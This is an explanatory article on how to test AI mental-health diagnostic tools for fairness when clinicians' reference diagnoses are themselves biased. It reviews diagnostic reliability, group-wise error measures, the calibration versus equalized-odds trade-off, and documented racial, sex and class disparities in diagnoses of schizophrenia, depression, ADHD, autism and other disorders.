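# Evaluating AI diagnostic fairness in mental health when clinicians' own diagnoses are biased

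## How mental disorders are diagnosed and how a diagnostic tool is tested for fairness

An AI diagnostic tool for mental health is software that takes in information about a person, such as medical records, questionnaire answers or a recorded interview, and returns a diagnosis or a score for how likely one is. To evaluate its fairness, testers measure whether it errs equally often, and in the same direction, for patients who differ in characteristics such as race, sex or age. They count errors by comparing the tool's output for each patient with a reference diagnosis, which is usually the one a clinician gave. This method is unreliable if clinicians themselves make more mistakes with some groups than with others, as research on race and schizophrenia suggests they do.

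### What a diagnosis rests on

Most mental disorders have no diagnostic blood test or scan. The clinician compares published criteria with what the patient reports, what relatives and earlier notes add, and how the patient behaves during the assessment. The main criteria are in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes, and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Under the DSM, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause distress or interfere with ordinary life. A diagnosis of schizophrenia requires a combination of symptoms such as delusions, hallucinations and disorganized speech, with some sign of disturbance lasting six months. The clinician must also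 rule out a mood disorder that would explain the psychosis better.

Clinicians counting symptoms must make difficult judgments, such as whether a flat manner is a symptom or whether a patient's low mood began before they started hearing voices. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, attribute this difficulty to the lack of specific biomarkers, which leaves clinicians to rely on signs open to interpretation and bias.

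In ordinary practice, a clinician asks the patient questions in whatever order seems sensible and then names a disorder. This routine clinical diagnosis goes into the medical record. Researchers want more repeatable diagnoses, so they use structured interviews, which have fixed questions and scoring rules. The best known is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is shorter. Few clinicians use either in daily work.

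A self-report questionnaire takes even less of a clinician's time, because the patient fills it in alone. The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a total of 10 or more is the usual cut-off for a positive screen. The total measures reported symptoms, which can have causes other than depression, so a positive screen is a reason to assess someone further. Questionnaire results often differ from clinicians' diagnoses. In *Depression symptomatology and diagnosis*, a study in two urban primary care settings, doctors had diagnosed a depressive disorder in only 31% of the 229 patients who scored 10 or more.

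### How often clinicians agree

Two clinicians often disagree about the same person, even when there is no difference between patient groups. In a classic 1971 study, Kendell and colleagues showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two audiences disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The Americans diagnosed schizophrenia for much of what the British would have called depression, mania, neurosis or personality disorder. Since both audiences watched the same tapes, differences between patients could not explain the disagreement. The finding helped push psychiatry toward the explicit diagnostic criteria introduced in the third edition of the DSM in 1980.

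Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, because raw agreement is misleading. Two doctors who both diagnose depression in most of their patients will often coincide by luck. Kappa strips the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the doctors agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who each read up to two of nine written cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors reading the same case agreed 54.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% expected by chance. That is 41.8 of the 86.9 percentage points available above chance, or 0.48. This statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, uses the same scale and can handle many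 raters. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

The doctors disagreed mostly about schizophrenia. After reading the bipolar case, 94% of them gave the diagnosis the study's experts had settled on, compared with 37%, 43% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. In one of those three, more doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder than schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues regard their figure for agreement as close to an upper bound because every doctor had identical information. That is plausible, though doctors in real consultations can also ask follow-up questions.

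*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports how often clinicians agreed when diagnosing the same patient. Eleven academic centers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then completed a checklist of criteria. Agreement between the two clinicians, measured by pooled kappa, was 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. Agreement also varied by site. For bipolar I, the kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

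Regier and colleagues graded anything from 0.40 to 0.59 as good. Boberg and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, so the numbers are a better guide than the labels. The figure for depression is low partly because some patients have several disorders at once. If one clinician records PTSD, depression and anxiety while another decides that PTSD covers all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the rest. The trials also leave a gap in the evidence on fairness, because investigators enrolled only patients who could speak and read English. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, warned that reliability might differ for patients with less education or less fluent English.

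Other evidence is more encouraging. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies and found kappas between 0.60 and 0.73, with 0.70 for psychotic disorders. However, the studies varied enormously, and kappas tend to be higher when researchers select clear-cut patients and train the raters, as they did in the trials for the DSM's fourth edition. The lower figures are probably a better guide to the reliability of diagnoses in ordinary hospital records.

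Kappa depends on how common the diagnosis is, which can mislead a fairness evaluation. Suppose two clinicians agree on 90% of patients. If each gives the diagnosis to half the patients, kappa is 0.80. If each gives it to a tenth, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. So if one group receives the diagnosis far more often than another, a tool's kappa with clinicians may differ between the groups even when its rate of agreement with them is the same.

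### How well routine diagnoses match structured interviews

Most medical records contain routine diagnoses, so what anyone can learn from records is limited by how well those diagnoses agree with more careful methods. Rocha Neto and colleagues pooled 15 comparisons between routine and structured diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found a mean kappa of 0.41, with individual results from 0.12 to 0.66. *Meta-analyses of agreement between diagnoses made from clinical evaluations* (2009), an earlier review of 38 articles and 15,967 people by Rettew and colleagues, found a kappa of 0.27 for all disorders together.

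The mismatch depends heavily on where the patients come from. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009), by Mitchell and colleagues, pooled studies of family doctors working without aids. Across 19 of those studies, only 42% of the patients diagnosed with depression had it according to the more rigorous assessment. Agreement was higher in *Frequency and correlates of inaccurate psychiatric diagnoses in 401 adults*, where the MINI confirmed 89.5% of clinical diagnoses of major depression among inpatients. That study included only patients who already had the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how often the hospital missed depression.

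Structured interviews are more consistent than routine practice, but they can still give the same wrong diagnosis each time. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies in which researchers interviewed the same people twice. Kappa was 0.69 overall but 0.55 for nonaffective psychoses, the group that includes schizophrenia. Agreement with a fuller assessment can be much lower. *Does method matter?* compared the SCID with diagnoses based on several interviews during the hospital stay, for 55 people on a first admission with psychosis, and found a kappa of 0.21.

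### The AI tools and their users

Developers train record-based models on past notes, prescriptions and billing codes to predict the diagnosis a clinician entered, which is called the label. Rocha Neto and colleagues note that such projects depend on the accuracy of routine diagnosis. For autism, developers have built classifiers that use a parent's questionnaire answers or short videos of a child. Human raters or software score the videos for features such as eye contact. Both kinds of tool are mainly for clinics and health systems.

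Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read an interview transcript or talk with the person directly. They also reach a wider public. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, December 2026) reported that Black Americans turn to AI because of gaps in access to care, though they fear it is racially biased. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies, 31 of them on diagnosis. Only 13 of the 41 ran the most important test, which is to check a model against clinicians using real patient data. The rest replaced patient data with substitutes such as exam questions, invented cases and social media posts. More than half of the studies tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

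### Measuring errors group by group

The standard measures are easiest to understand with patient counts. The table below uses invented numbers and treats a clinic's own doctors as the diagnostic tool. It covers 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group truly have schizophrenia. In both groups, the doctors diagnose schizophrenia in 90% of the patients who have it. They also diagnose it in 5% of the White patients and 20% of the Black patients who don't have it.

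| | White, has schizophrenia | White, does not | Black, has schizophrenia | Black, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnose schizophrenia | 180 | 40 | 180 | 160 |
| Doctors do not | 20 | 760 | 20 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the doctors identify, which is 180 of 200 (90%) in both groups. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom they correctly clear, which is 760 of 800 (95%) for White patients and 640 of 800 (80%) for Black patients. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5% for White patients and 20% for Black patients. Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that requires sensitivity and the false positive rate to each be the same in every group. These doctors fail it because their false positive rates differ, which an evaluator who checked only sensitivity would miss.

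A tool that gives scores is calibrated if, within each group, the scores match how often patients have the disorder, so that about 30% of patients with a score of 30% have it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, calibration compares groups on the share of diagnosed patients who have the disorder and the share of undiagnosed patients who have it. The doctors' diagnoses also fail on calibration, because 180 of the 220 White patients diagnosed with schizophrenia have it (82%), compared with 180 of the 340 Black patients (53%).

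All of these figures except the calibration of raw scores depend on the cut-off at which a score becomes a diagnosis, and a summary of accuracy can hide the effect. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, ran 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule on 189 interviews and compared the results with the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm. Two of the models ranked people almost equally well but gave very different results at the cut-off of 10. Per 100 people, of whom 30 had a positive questionnaire, one model flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30 (a sensitivity of 53% and a false positive rate of about 11%), while the other flagged 80 and missed one (97% and 73%). Women and men also differed slightly in their questionnaire scores, and 16% of the combinations reversed the direction of that difference. An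 evaluator therefore has to test the exact configuration that a clinic will run.

### Why the criteria can conflict

An imperfect tool can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration only if the disorder is equally common in the two groups. This is because the odds that a person with a positive result has the disorder equal the odds of the disorder in that person's group, multiplied by sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate.

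A tool with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate in both groups satisfies equalized odds exactly. A positive result from it multiplies the odds that a patient has the disorder by 18. In a group where 20% have the disorder, a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1, so 82% of flagged patients have it. In a group where 10% have the disorder, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, so 67% of flagged patients have it. If a doctor responds to every positive result in the same way, a larger share of the people treated in the second group will be healthy.

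If the developer adjusts the tool so that its results mean the same thing in both groups, it must flag about 94 of every 1,000 people in the group with the lower rate. Of those 94, 77 have the disorder, as do 23 of the 906 people it clears. This restores calibration, but sensitivity in that group drops from 90% to 77% and the false positive rate from 5% to 1.9%. The tool no longer satisfies equalized odds, which harms the people whose illness it now misses. A more accurate tool can reduce the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, but only a tool that makes no errors can avoid it.

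In the invented clinic, the true rate of schizophrenia is 20% in both groups, so the conflict should not arise. But the clinic's records list the diagnosis for 22% of White patients and 34% of Black patients. An evaluator who treats those records as the truth will conclude that the disorder is more common among Black patients, and will face a conflict that the doctors' errors created.

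## Which groups clinicians diagnose differently, and by how much

In real American records, the racial gaps in schizophrenia diagnoses are about as large as the invented clinic's, and the gaps for depression and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) run in the opposite direction. These gaps are disparities, meaning differences in how often groups receive a diagnosis. A disparity alone isn't enough to determine how much of it is error.

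Researchers usually report a disparity as a ratio, and the type of ratio affects how large it looks. A relative risk divides one group's rate by the other's, so for the clinic's Black and White patients it is 34% over 22%, or 1.55. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, here 340 to 660 against 220 to 780, which gives 1.83. The two ratios are nearly equal when a diagnosis is rare and differ more as it becomes common, so an odds ratio from a psychiatric ward can make the difference in rates look larger than it is. A hazard ratio comes from studies that follow people over time and can be interpreted much like a relative risk.

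Most studies compare only how often people in each group are diagnosed. A few look instead at people who report symptoms and count how many of them a clinician has diagnosed. This comes much closer to measuring sensitivity, so these studies are more useful to an evaluator than their size suggests.

### Psychosis

The most thorough American estimate for schizophrenia comes from *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024), a review of the literature up to December 2022. Across 19 comparisons, Black people's odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.07 times those of White people (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.61). The ratio was 2.22 among hospital inpatients and 1.86 in outpatient or mixed settings. The invented clinic's 1.83 is therefore a realistic disparity, but its doctors' errors explain the entire gap, which nobody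 can assume of a real clinic.

The pooled odds ratio of 2.07 combines studies whose results ranged from slightly lower odds for Black patients to about five times the odds, and chance explains almost none of this variation. Van der Ven and colleagues pooled unadjusted odds ratios because the original studies adjusted for age, income and other factors too inconsistently for the adjusted ratios to be combined. Evaluators can use 2.07 as a summary of the American literature, but the ratio at a particular hospital will probably differ.

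The evidence for other groups is thinner. The pooled odds ratios relative to White people were 1.12 for Latino people and 1.43 for Asian people, and neither is statistically distinguishable from 1. Among inpatients alone, Asian people had 1.84 times the odds of White people, though this is based on only three estimates. An "other" category that combined American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people had 1.81 times the odds, based on five estimates.

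Many of these studies compare people already in psychiatric care, so they can't show how often each group in the wider population receives the diagnosis. *Disparities in Psychotic Disorder Diagnoses and Other Negative Health Outcomes*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes a study that can. NIMH took part in the study, which examined the records of almost 6 million Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California from 2009 to 2019. Each year clinicians newly diagnosed schizophrenia or another nonaffective psychosis in about 7.5 of every 10,000 Black members and 3.6 of every 10,000 White members.

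After adjustment for age and sex, the hazard ratio relative to White members was 2.13 for Black members and 1.85 for American Indian and Alaska Native members. Hispanic and Asian members received the diagnosis less often than White members, with ratios of 0.91 and 0.72. Further adjustment for factors such as employment and neighborhood deprivation reduced the Black–White ratio to 1.73. Black members also had a higher rate of affective psychosis, or psychosis with a mood disorder (hazard ratio 1.76). These results come from one insured population in one state, and NIMH notes that misdiagnosis might have influenced them.

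The English disparities are much larger. Halvorsrud, Nazroo and colleagues (2019), in *Ethnic inequalities in the incidence of diagnosis of severe mental illness*, pooled 28 studies of new diagnoses and compared each ethnic group with the majority population. The relative risk of a schizophrenia diagnosis was 5.72 for Black African people, 5.20 for Black Caribbean people, 2.27 for South Asian people, and 2.24 for people from White minorities, such as the Irish and Poles. The relative risks for affective psychosis were lower, at 4.07 for Black African people and 2.91 for Black Caribbean people.

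Halvorsrud and colleagues could count only people who reached a mental health service or hospital. Their data run from the 1960s to 2013, so the figures are weak evidence about English practice today. Some of the ratios are also imprecise, with an interval of 3.87 to 8.46 for Black African people.

The English ratios are larger than the American ones, and counting methods don't fully explain the difference. English researchers counted whole populations while American ones generally counted patients, but the Kaiser study counted a whole membership and still found a ratio of only about 2. The groups also differ, since those in the English studies are largely migrants and their descendants. Whatever the reason, records from the two countries contain disparities of very different sizes, so a tool trained on one country's records needs a new evaluation in the other.

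### Depression and anxiety

American clinicians diagnose depression less often in Black patients than in White patients. *Race and the clinical diagnosis of depression in new primary care patients* (2012) used a national survey of 168,482 primary care visits. Doctors recorded depression at about 2% of White patients' first visits and 0.5% of Black patients' first visits. The gap was narrower at return visits, at 3% and 2%. The survey had no separate measure of who was depressed, so its data can't separate missed cases from healthy patients.

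Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, did have such a measure. They linked a Michigan survey of women who had recently given birth to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. They kept only the 1,216 mothers who reported depression during pregnancy or scored positive on two questions about low mood and loss of interest after the birth. They checked whether a clinician had diagnosed a mood or anxiety disorder between one year before and one year after delivery.

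Clinicians had diagnosed 44.5% of the White mothers and 27.2% of the Black mothers. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and recent stressful events, White mothers' odds of a diagnosis were 2.33 times those of Black mothers. The births took place between 2016 and 2020, just after national bodies recommended that clinicians screen every pregnant and postpartum woman for depression. The gap did not narrow over the period, as the adjusted rate fell by about three percentage points in both groups.

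This is some of the best evidence that clinicians under-recognize depression in one group, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a positive answer to two questions doesn't establish a disorder, as the PHQ-9 results in primary care showed. The second concerns mothers who entered the study by reporting depression during pregnancy. Women whose doctors had told them they were depressed were presumably more likely to report it, and if doctors told White women more often, the study would overstate the gap.

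By contrast, Haight and colleagues surveyed mothers in seven US jurisdictions and found no racial difference in how many reported a depression diagnosis. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of these women reported depression that no clinician had diagnosed.

Evidence on Latino and Asian patients often concerns treatment rather than diagnosis. *Disparity in Depression Treatment Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Populations in the United States* (Alegría et al., 2008) used national household interviews to find people who had had a depressive disorder in the past year. About 40% of the White people had received no mental health treatment, compared with 59% of African Americans, 64% of Latinos and 69% of Asians. Some of these people never sought help, so the figures don't measure exactly how many cases doctors miss, but they make it very unlikely that medical records capture depression equally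 well in every group.

### ADHD and disruptive behavior in children

A child who won't sit still, ignores instructions and gets into trouble at school could receive several diagnoses. ADHD covers persistent inattention, hyperactivity and impulsiveness. Oppositional defiant disorder covers persistent anger and defiance, and conduct disorder covers aggression, theft and serious rule-breaking. Psychiatrists group the last two as disruptive behavior disorders. A child diagnosed with ADHD is more likely to receive medication and help at school, while a disruptive behavior diagnosis can be brought up if the child goes to court.

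Savage, Saint-Hilaire and colleagues (2024), in *Racial disparities in the diagnosis of disruptive behavior disorders*, analyzed hospital discharge data on 700,770 American children from 2017 to 2019. Among children diagnosed with either a disruptive behavior disorder or ADHD, but not both, the odds that the diagnosis was a disruptive behavior disorder were 2.18 times as high for Native American children as for White children. The odds were 1.88 times as high for Asian children, 1.40 for Black children and 1.20 for Hispanic children. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, insurance and local income.

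The 1.40 for Black children comes mostly from their lower odds of an ADHD diagnosis. Among all the hospitalized children, Black children had 0.80 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis that White children had, and 1.05 times the odds of a disruptive behavior diagnosis. An evaluator who looked only at disruptive behavior disorders would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

Broader health records show a wider gap in both directions. *Large-scale analysis reveals racial disparities in the prevalence of ADHD* (Shalaby, Sengupta and Williams, 2024) examined diagnoses that 50 American healthcare organizations recorded between 2013 and 2023. Compared with White patients, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis and 1.61 times the odds of a conduct or oppositional diagnosis. By subtype, the odds ratio was 0.45 for mainly inattentive ADHD and 1.03 for mainly hyperactive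 ADHD, which is harder to overlook in a classroom. For conduct disorder that began in childhood, it was 2.28.

Part of the gap in ADHD diagnosis arises in adulthood. Shalaby and colleagues included adults and found that the average age at ADHD diagnosis was 23.9 for White patients and 15.7 for Black patients. The age patterns in childhood were nearly identical, and the difference came from the large number of White people diagnosed between 18 and 40.

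In *Racial Disparities in Diagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Shi, Hunter Guevara and colleagues (2021) followed 238,011 privately insured children from birth. By age 12, clinicians had diagnosed ADHD in 14.2% of White children, 11.8% of Black children and 6.1% of Asian children. The adjusted hazard ratios relative to White children were 0.83 for Black children, 0.77 for Hispanic children and 0.48 for Asian children. Before adjustment, the ratio for Black children was 0.94, statistically indistinguishable from 1. Clinicians diagnosed ADHD more often in poorer children and in the South, which probably hid some of the racial gap before adjustment.

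Among the children with ADHD, Shi and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how often clinicians also diagnosed oppositional or disruptive disorders. This is compatible with the hospital data, because Savage and colleagues left children with both diagnoses out of their main comparison, but it suggests that the imbalance is smaller once a child has an ADHD diagnosis. Shi and colleagues also cite two national surveys in which parents reported ADHD more often in Black children than in White children, so the direction of the Black–White gap depends on whether researchers ask parents or count billing codes. The much lower rate in Asian children is more consistent, though fewer researchers have studied it.

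### Autism

Diagnostic disparities can change quickly, as they have for autism. Every two years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates how common autism is among 8-year-olds, using health and school records from a network of sites. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (Baio, Wiggins and colleagues, 2018) reports that from 2002 to 2012, the rate among White children was 20% to 30% higher than among Black children and 50% to 70% higher than among Hispanic children. Wealthier neighborhoods also had higher rates. By 2014, the Black–White gap had shrunk at most sites.

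*Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, which covers 2018, found similar rates in most racial and ethnic groups. The report of the same title on 2020 found that the order seen in earlier years had reversed, with 24.3 White children per 1,000 identified as autistic, compared with 29.3 Black, 31.6 Hispanic and 33.4 Asian or Pacific Islander children. In data for 2022, *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal, with rates per 1,000 of 27.7 for White, 33.0 for Hispanic, 36.6 for Black and 38.2 for Asian or Pacific Islander children. Wealthier neighborhoods also no longer had higher rates. Rates did not differ by neighborhood income at 11 of the 16 sites, and were higher in poorer neighborhoods at the other five.

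In 2014, the CDC had experienced clinicians review the behavior described in each child's evaluations and decide whether it met the criteria for autism. Since 2018, it has counted a child if the records contain an autism diagnosis, an autism classification for special education or a billing code, so the newer figures reflect local decisions more directly. This change can't explain the shift between 2018 and 2020, because the CDC used the same method in both years.

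The reversal may also be less complete than it looks. In 2022, 52.8% of the Black autistic children with cognitive test results had an intellectual disability, compared with 32.7% of the White ones. Applying these shares to the overall rates gives about 19 per 1,000 Black children and 9 per 1,000 White children with both conditions, and about 17 and 19 per 1,000 with autism but no intellectual disability. This estimate is rough because only 61% of the autistic children had cognitive results, but it suggests that the higher overall rate in Black children comes from those with an intellectual disability. Clinicians may still be missing Black autistic children who don't have one.

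*Social Determinants of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* supports the same conclusion. In this study of US children, Black and Hispanic children had substantially lower odds of autism than White children after adjustment for family finances and neighborhood. The CDC counts show how many children in each group have an autism diagnosis, while the adjusted odds compare children in similar circumstances.

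A child can also receive the right diagnosis late. *The Diagnosis of Autism*, a review, cites research by Constantino and colleagues in which Black children waited an average of 42.3 months between a parent's first stated concern and the diagnosis. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* puts the age at diagnosis at about 5 years 4 months for Black children, compared with a national median of 4 years 1 month. Baio and colleagues, however, found no significant racial difference in the median age at diagnosis in 2014. Their median includes only children with a recorded diagnosis by age 8, and leaving out later diagnoses could make delays look smaller than they are.

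Some of the delay may come from an earlier wrong diagnosis. *Prior Diagnoses and Age of Diagnosis in Children Later Diagnosed with Autism* describes a study by Mandell and colleagues of autistic children on Medicaid in Philadelphia in the late 1990s. Black children were five times as likely as White children to have been diagnosed with adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress, instead of ADHD, and more than 2.5 times as likely to have been diagnosed with conduct disorder. The data are old, but *Exploring Factors of Diagnostic Timing Among Black Autistic Youth* more recently found that children whose Black caregivers reported a misdiagnosis had higher odds of a late autism diagnosis. The families with late diagnoses had also noticed the first signs later, so clinicians were not the only source of delay.

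### Sex, class and the expected patient

Clinicians diagnose ADHD far less often in girls than in boys. In the birth cohort Shi and colleagues followed, the hazard ratio for girls compared with boys was 0.40. In the records Shalaby and colleagues used, which include adults, the odds ratio for White women and girls compared with White men and boys was 0.69, and for the inattentive form it was 0.93. The gap may be smaller in records that include adults because clinicians missed many girls and diagnosed some of them as women, or because women seek an assessment more readily than men. Black women and girls had the lowest diagnosis rate of the four race and sex groups, with 0.60 times the odds of White women and girls and 0.47 times the odds of Black men and boys.

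In the CDC's autism counts, the ratio of boys to girls was about 4.5 to 1 from 2006 to 2012, 4.2 to 1 in 2018, 3.8 to 1 in 2020 and 3.4 to 1 in 2022. A real biological difference would not shrink that fast, so clinicians and schools must have been missing some girls. Many of those girls probably had no intellectual disability, since the share of autistic girls in the counts who had one fell from about 60% in 2000–2002 to about 35% in 2010–2012. Nobody knows what the ratio would be if clinicians found every autistic child.

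Clinicians diagnose borderline personality disorder, a pattern of unstable moods, relationships and self-image, more often in women than in men. The DSM-5 (2013) put the female share of people with the diagnosis at about 75%. Grant and colleagues (2008), in *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Borderline Personality Disorder*, interviewed a national sample of American adults and found the disorder in 6.2% of women and 5.6% of men. The interviewers were not psychiatrists, and women may be more likely to seek treatment. Even so, nearly equal rates in the population are hard to reconcile with a three-to-one ratio among the diagnosed unless clinics see or recognize a smaller share of the men who have the disorder.

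The stereotypical person with an eating disorder is a thin, affluent, young White woman. In *Disparities in Eating Disorder Diagnosis and Treatment*, Sonneville and Lipson (2018) surveyed American college students and studied the 1,747 who had symptoms of an eating disorder. Only about one in ten had ever been diagnosed, and women had 4.66 times men's odds of a diagnosis. Affluent students had 1.89 times the odds of having received treatment. In *The Impact of Client Race on Clinician Detection of Eating Disorders*, Gordon and colleagues (2006) gave clinicians a description of a fictional woman's disturbed eating and varied only her race. About 44% of the clinicians who read that she was White thought her eating was a problem, compared with about 17% of those who read that she was Black.

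Class differences vary by condition. Affluent students received more treatment for eating disorders, but in the birth cohort, children from households earning under $40,000 had 1.57 times the ADHD rate of those from households earning $200,000 or more. For autism, the advantage of wealthier neighborhoods disappeared within a few years.

### Why a single bias score misleads

Black Americans receive more diagnoses of schizophrenia and conduct disorder than White Americans, and fewer of depression and ADHD. A score averaged over disorders can hide these differences. In the invented clinic, doctors diagnose schizophrenia in 120 more Black patients than White patients. If they also diagnosed depression in 120 fewer Black patients, a test that counted total diagnoses per group would show no disparity. The clinic would still be giving some Black patients antipsychotics they didn't need and leaving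 others' depression untreated.

A single score for "bias against Black patients" also can't treat either more diagnoses or fewer as the harmful direction, because overdiagnosing schizophrenia and underdiagnosing depression both cause harm. A clinician who records conduct disorder for a child with ADHD makes both kinds of error at once. The direction can also change with the setting. Asian Americans had a lower rate of psychosis diagnoses than White Americans in Kaiser's records but higher odds of schizophrenia in studies of inpatients. An evaluator should therefore report sensitivity and the false positive rate separately for each disorder and group, in the setting where the clinic will use the tool.

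The table rates how well the evidence establishes each disparity. A high rating means the gap exists and is about the size shown. The ratings don't cover what causes the gap.

| Disorder | Group compared | Direction | Size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Black vs White, US | More often | Odds ratio 2.07 | High for direction, moderate for size: van der Ven and colleagues pooled 19 varied, unadjusted results |
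| Schizophrenia | Black African and Black Caribbean vs majority, England | More often | Relative risks 5.72 and 5.20 | High for direction: Halvorsrud and colleagues had data only to 2013 |
| Perinatal depression and anxiety | Black vs White mothers with symptoms, Michigan | Less often | 27% vs 45% diagnosed | Moderate: symptoms known, but one state |
| Conduct and oppositional disorders | Black vs White, US | More often | Odds ratio 1.61 | Moderate: very large sample, symptoms unknown |
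| ADHD | Black, Hispanic and Asian vs White children | Less often | Hazard ratios 0.83, 0.77 and 0.48 | Moderate: parent surveys conflict for Black children |
| ADHD | Girls vs boys | Less often | Hazard ratio 0.40 | High for the gap, low for how much is error |
| Autism | Black vs White children, US | Less often until the 2010s, more often since 2020 | 1.3 times the rate in 2022 | High for the counts, low for children without intellectual disability |
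| Autism | Girls vs boys | Less often | 1 to 3.4 in 2022 | High for the gap, low for how much is error |
| Borderline personality disorder | Women vs men | More often in clinics | About 3 to 1, against near equality in a survey | Moderate |
| Eating disorders | Men vs women students with symptoms | Less often | Women had 4.66 times the odds | Low to moderate: students' own reports, few diagnoses |

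## How much of the difference is clinician error

Clinicians might diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients because they judge the same condition differently, which is clinician bias, or because more of their Black patients have it. The number of diagnoses alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The invented clinic's records list schizophrenia for 220 of 1,000 White patients and 340 of 1,000 Black patients. Under the assumption so far that 20% of each group has the disorder, bias accounts for all 120 extra diagnoses. But the same records could come from a clinic where schizophrenia is more common among Black patients and the doctors make fewer mistakes with them. Each row of the table below shows a combination of prevalence and error rate that would produce 340 diagnoses, assuming the doctors catch 90% of patients who have the disorder.

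| Black patients who have schizophrenia | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | False positive rate | Extra diagnoses due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 160 | 20% | 120 of 120 |
| 250 | 225 | 115 | 15% | 78 of 120 |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 10% | 35 of 120 |
| 341 | 307 | 33 | 5% | 0 of 120 |

The last column shows how many wrong diagnoses the doctors would avoid if they had the same 5% false positive rate with Black patients as with White patients.

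The true rate of a disorder can differ between groups of a clinic's patients even if it is the same in the surrounding population. For example, if Black people with milder illnesses are less likely to reach a hospital, the Black patients on its wards will be sicker on average. To find out how much of a disparity is clinician error, researchers need information that the original diagnoses don't contain. They have looked for it mostly in studies of schizophrenia.

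### Diagnosing patients again without knowing their race

One approach is to have experts diagnose the same patients again without knowing their race. Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, did this with 195 Black and White inpatients at a Cincinnati hospital who had at least one psychotic symptom. Each patient received three diagnoses, including one from the ward psychiatrist at discharge and one from a trained interviewer using the SCID.

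For the third diagnosis, the researchers transcribed the SCID interview. Two investigators, one Black and one White, removed every reference to race from the transcript and the medical records, and rewrote the patient's speech in the neutral style of a Midwestern newscaster. Two psychiatrists then read the edited material and agreed on a diagnosis. To check that the editing had hidden race, the researchers asked the psychiatrists to guess each patient's race. They recognized Black patients no more often than chance would predict.

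The blinded experts diagnosed a mood disorder in 79 of the patients. The ward psychiatrists had diagnosed schizophrenia or a related disorder in 4 of the 17 Black men and 3 of the other 62 patients. Including schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia and a mood disorder, raises these figures to 8 of 17 (47%) and 9 of 62 (15%). The rate was not higher among Black women, as only 2 of 22 received any of these diagnoses.

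This is direct evidence of clinician bias, but it comes from a few patients in one hospital. The researchers analyzed only patients whom the experts had diagnosed with a mood disorder, so the results show clinicians wrongly diagnosing schizophrenia but not how often they missed it. We therefore can't tell from this study what share of the overall disparity is error. The experts never met the patients, so they, rather than the clinicians, might have been wrong. Strakowski and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the ward psychiatrists and the SCID interviewers did not diagnose schizophrenia in the same Black men.

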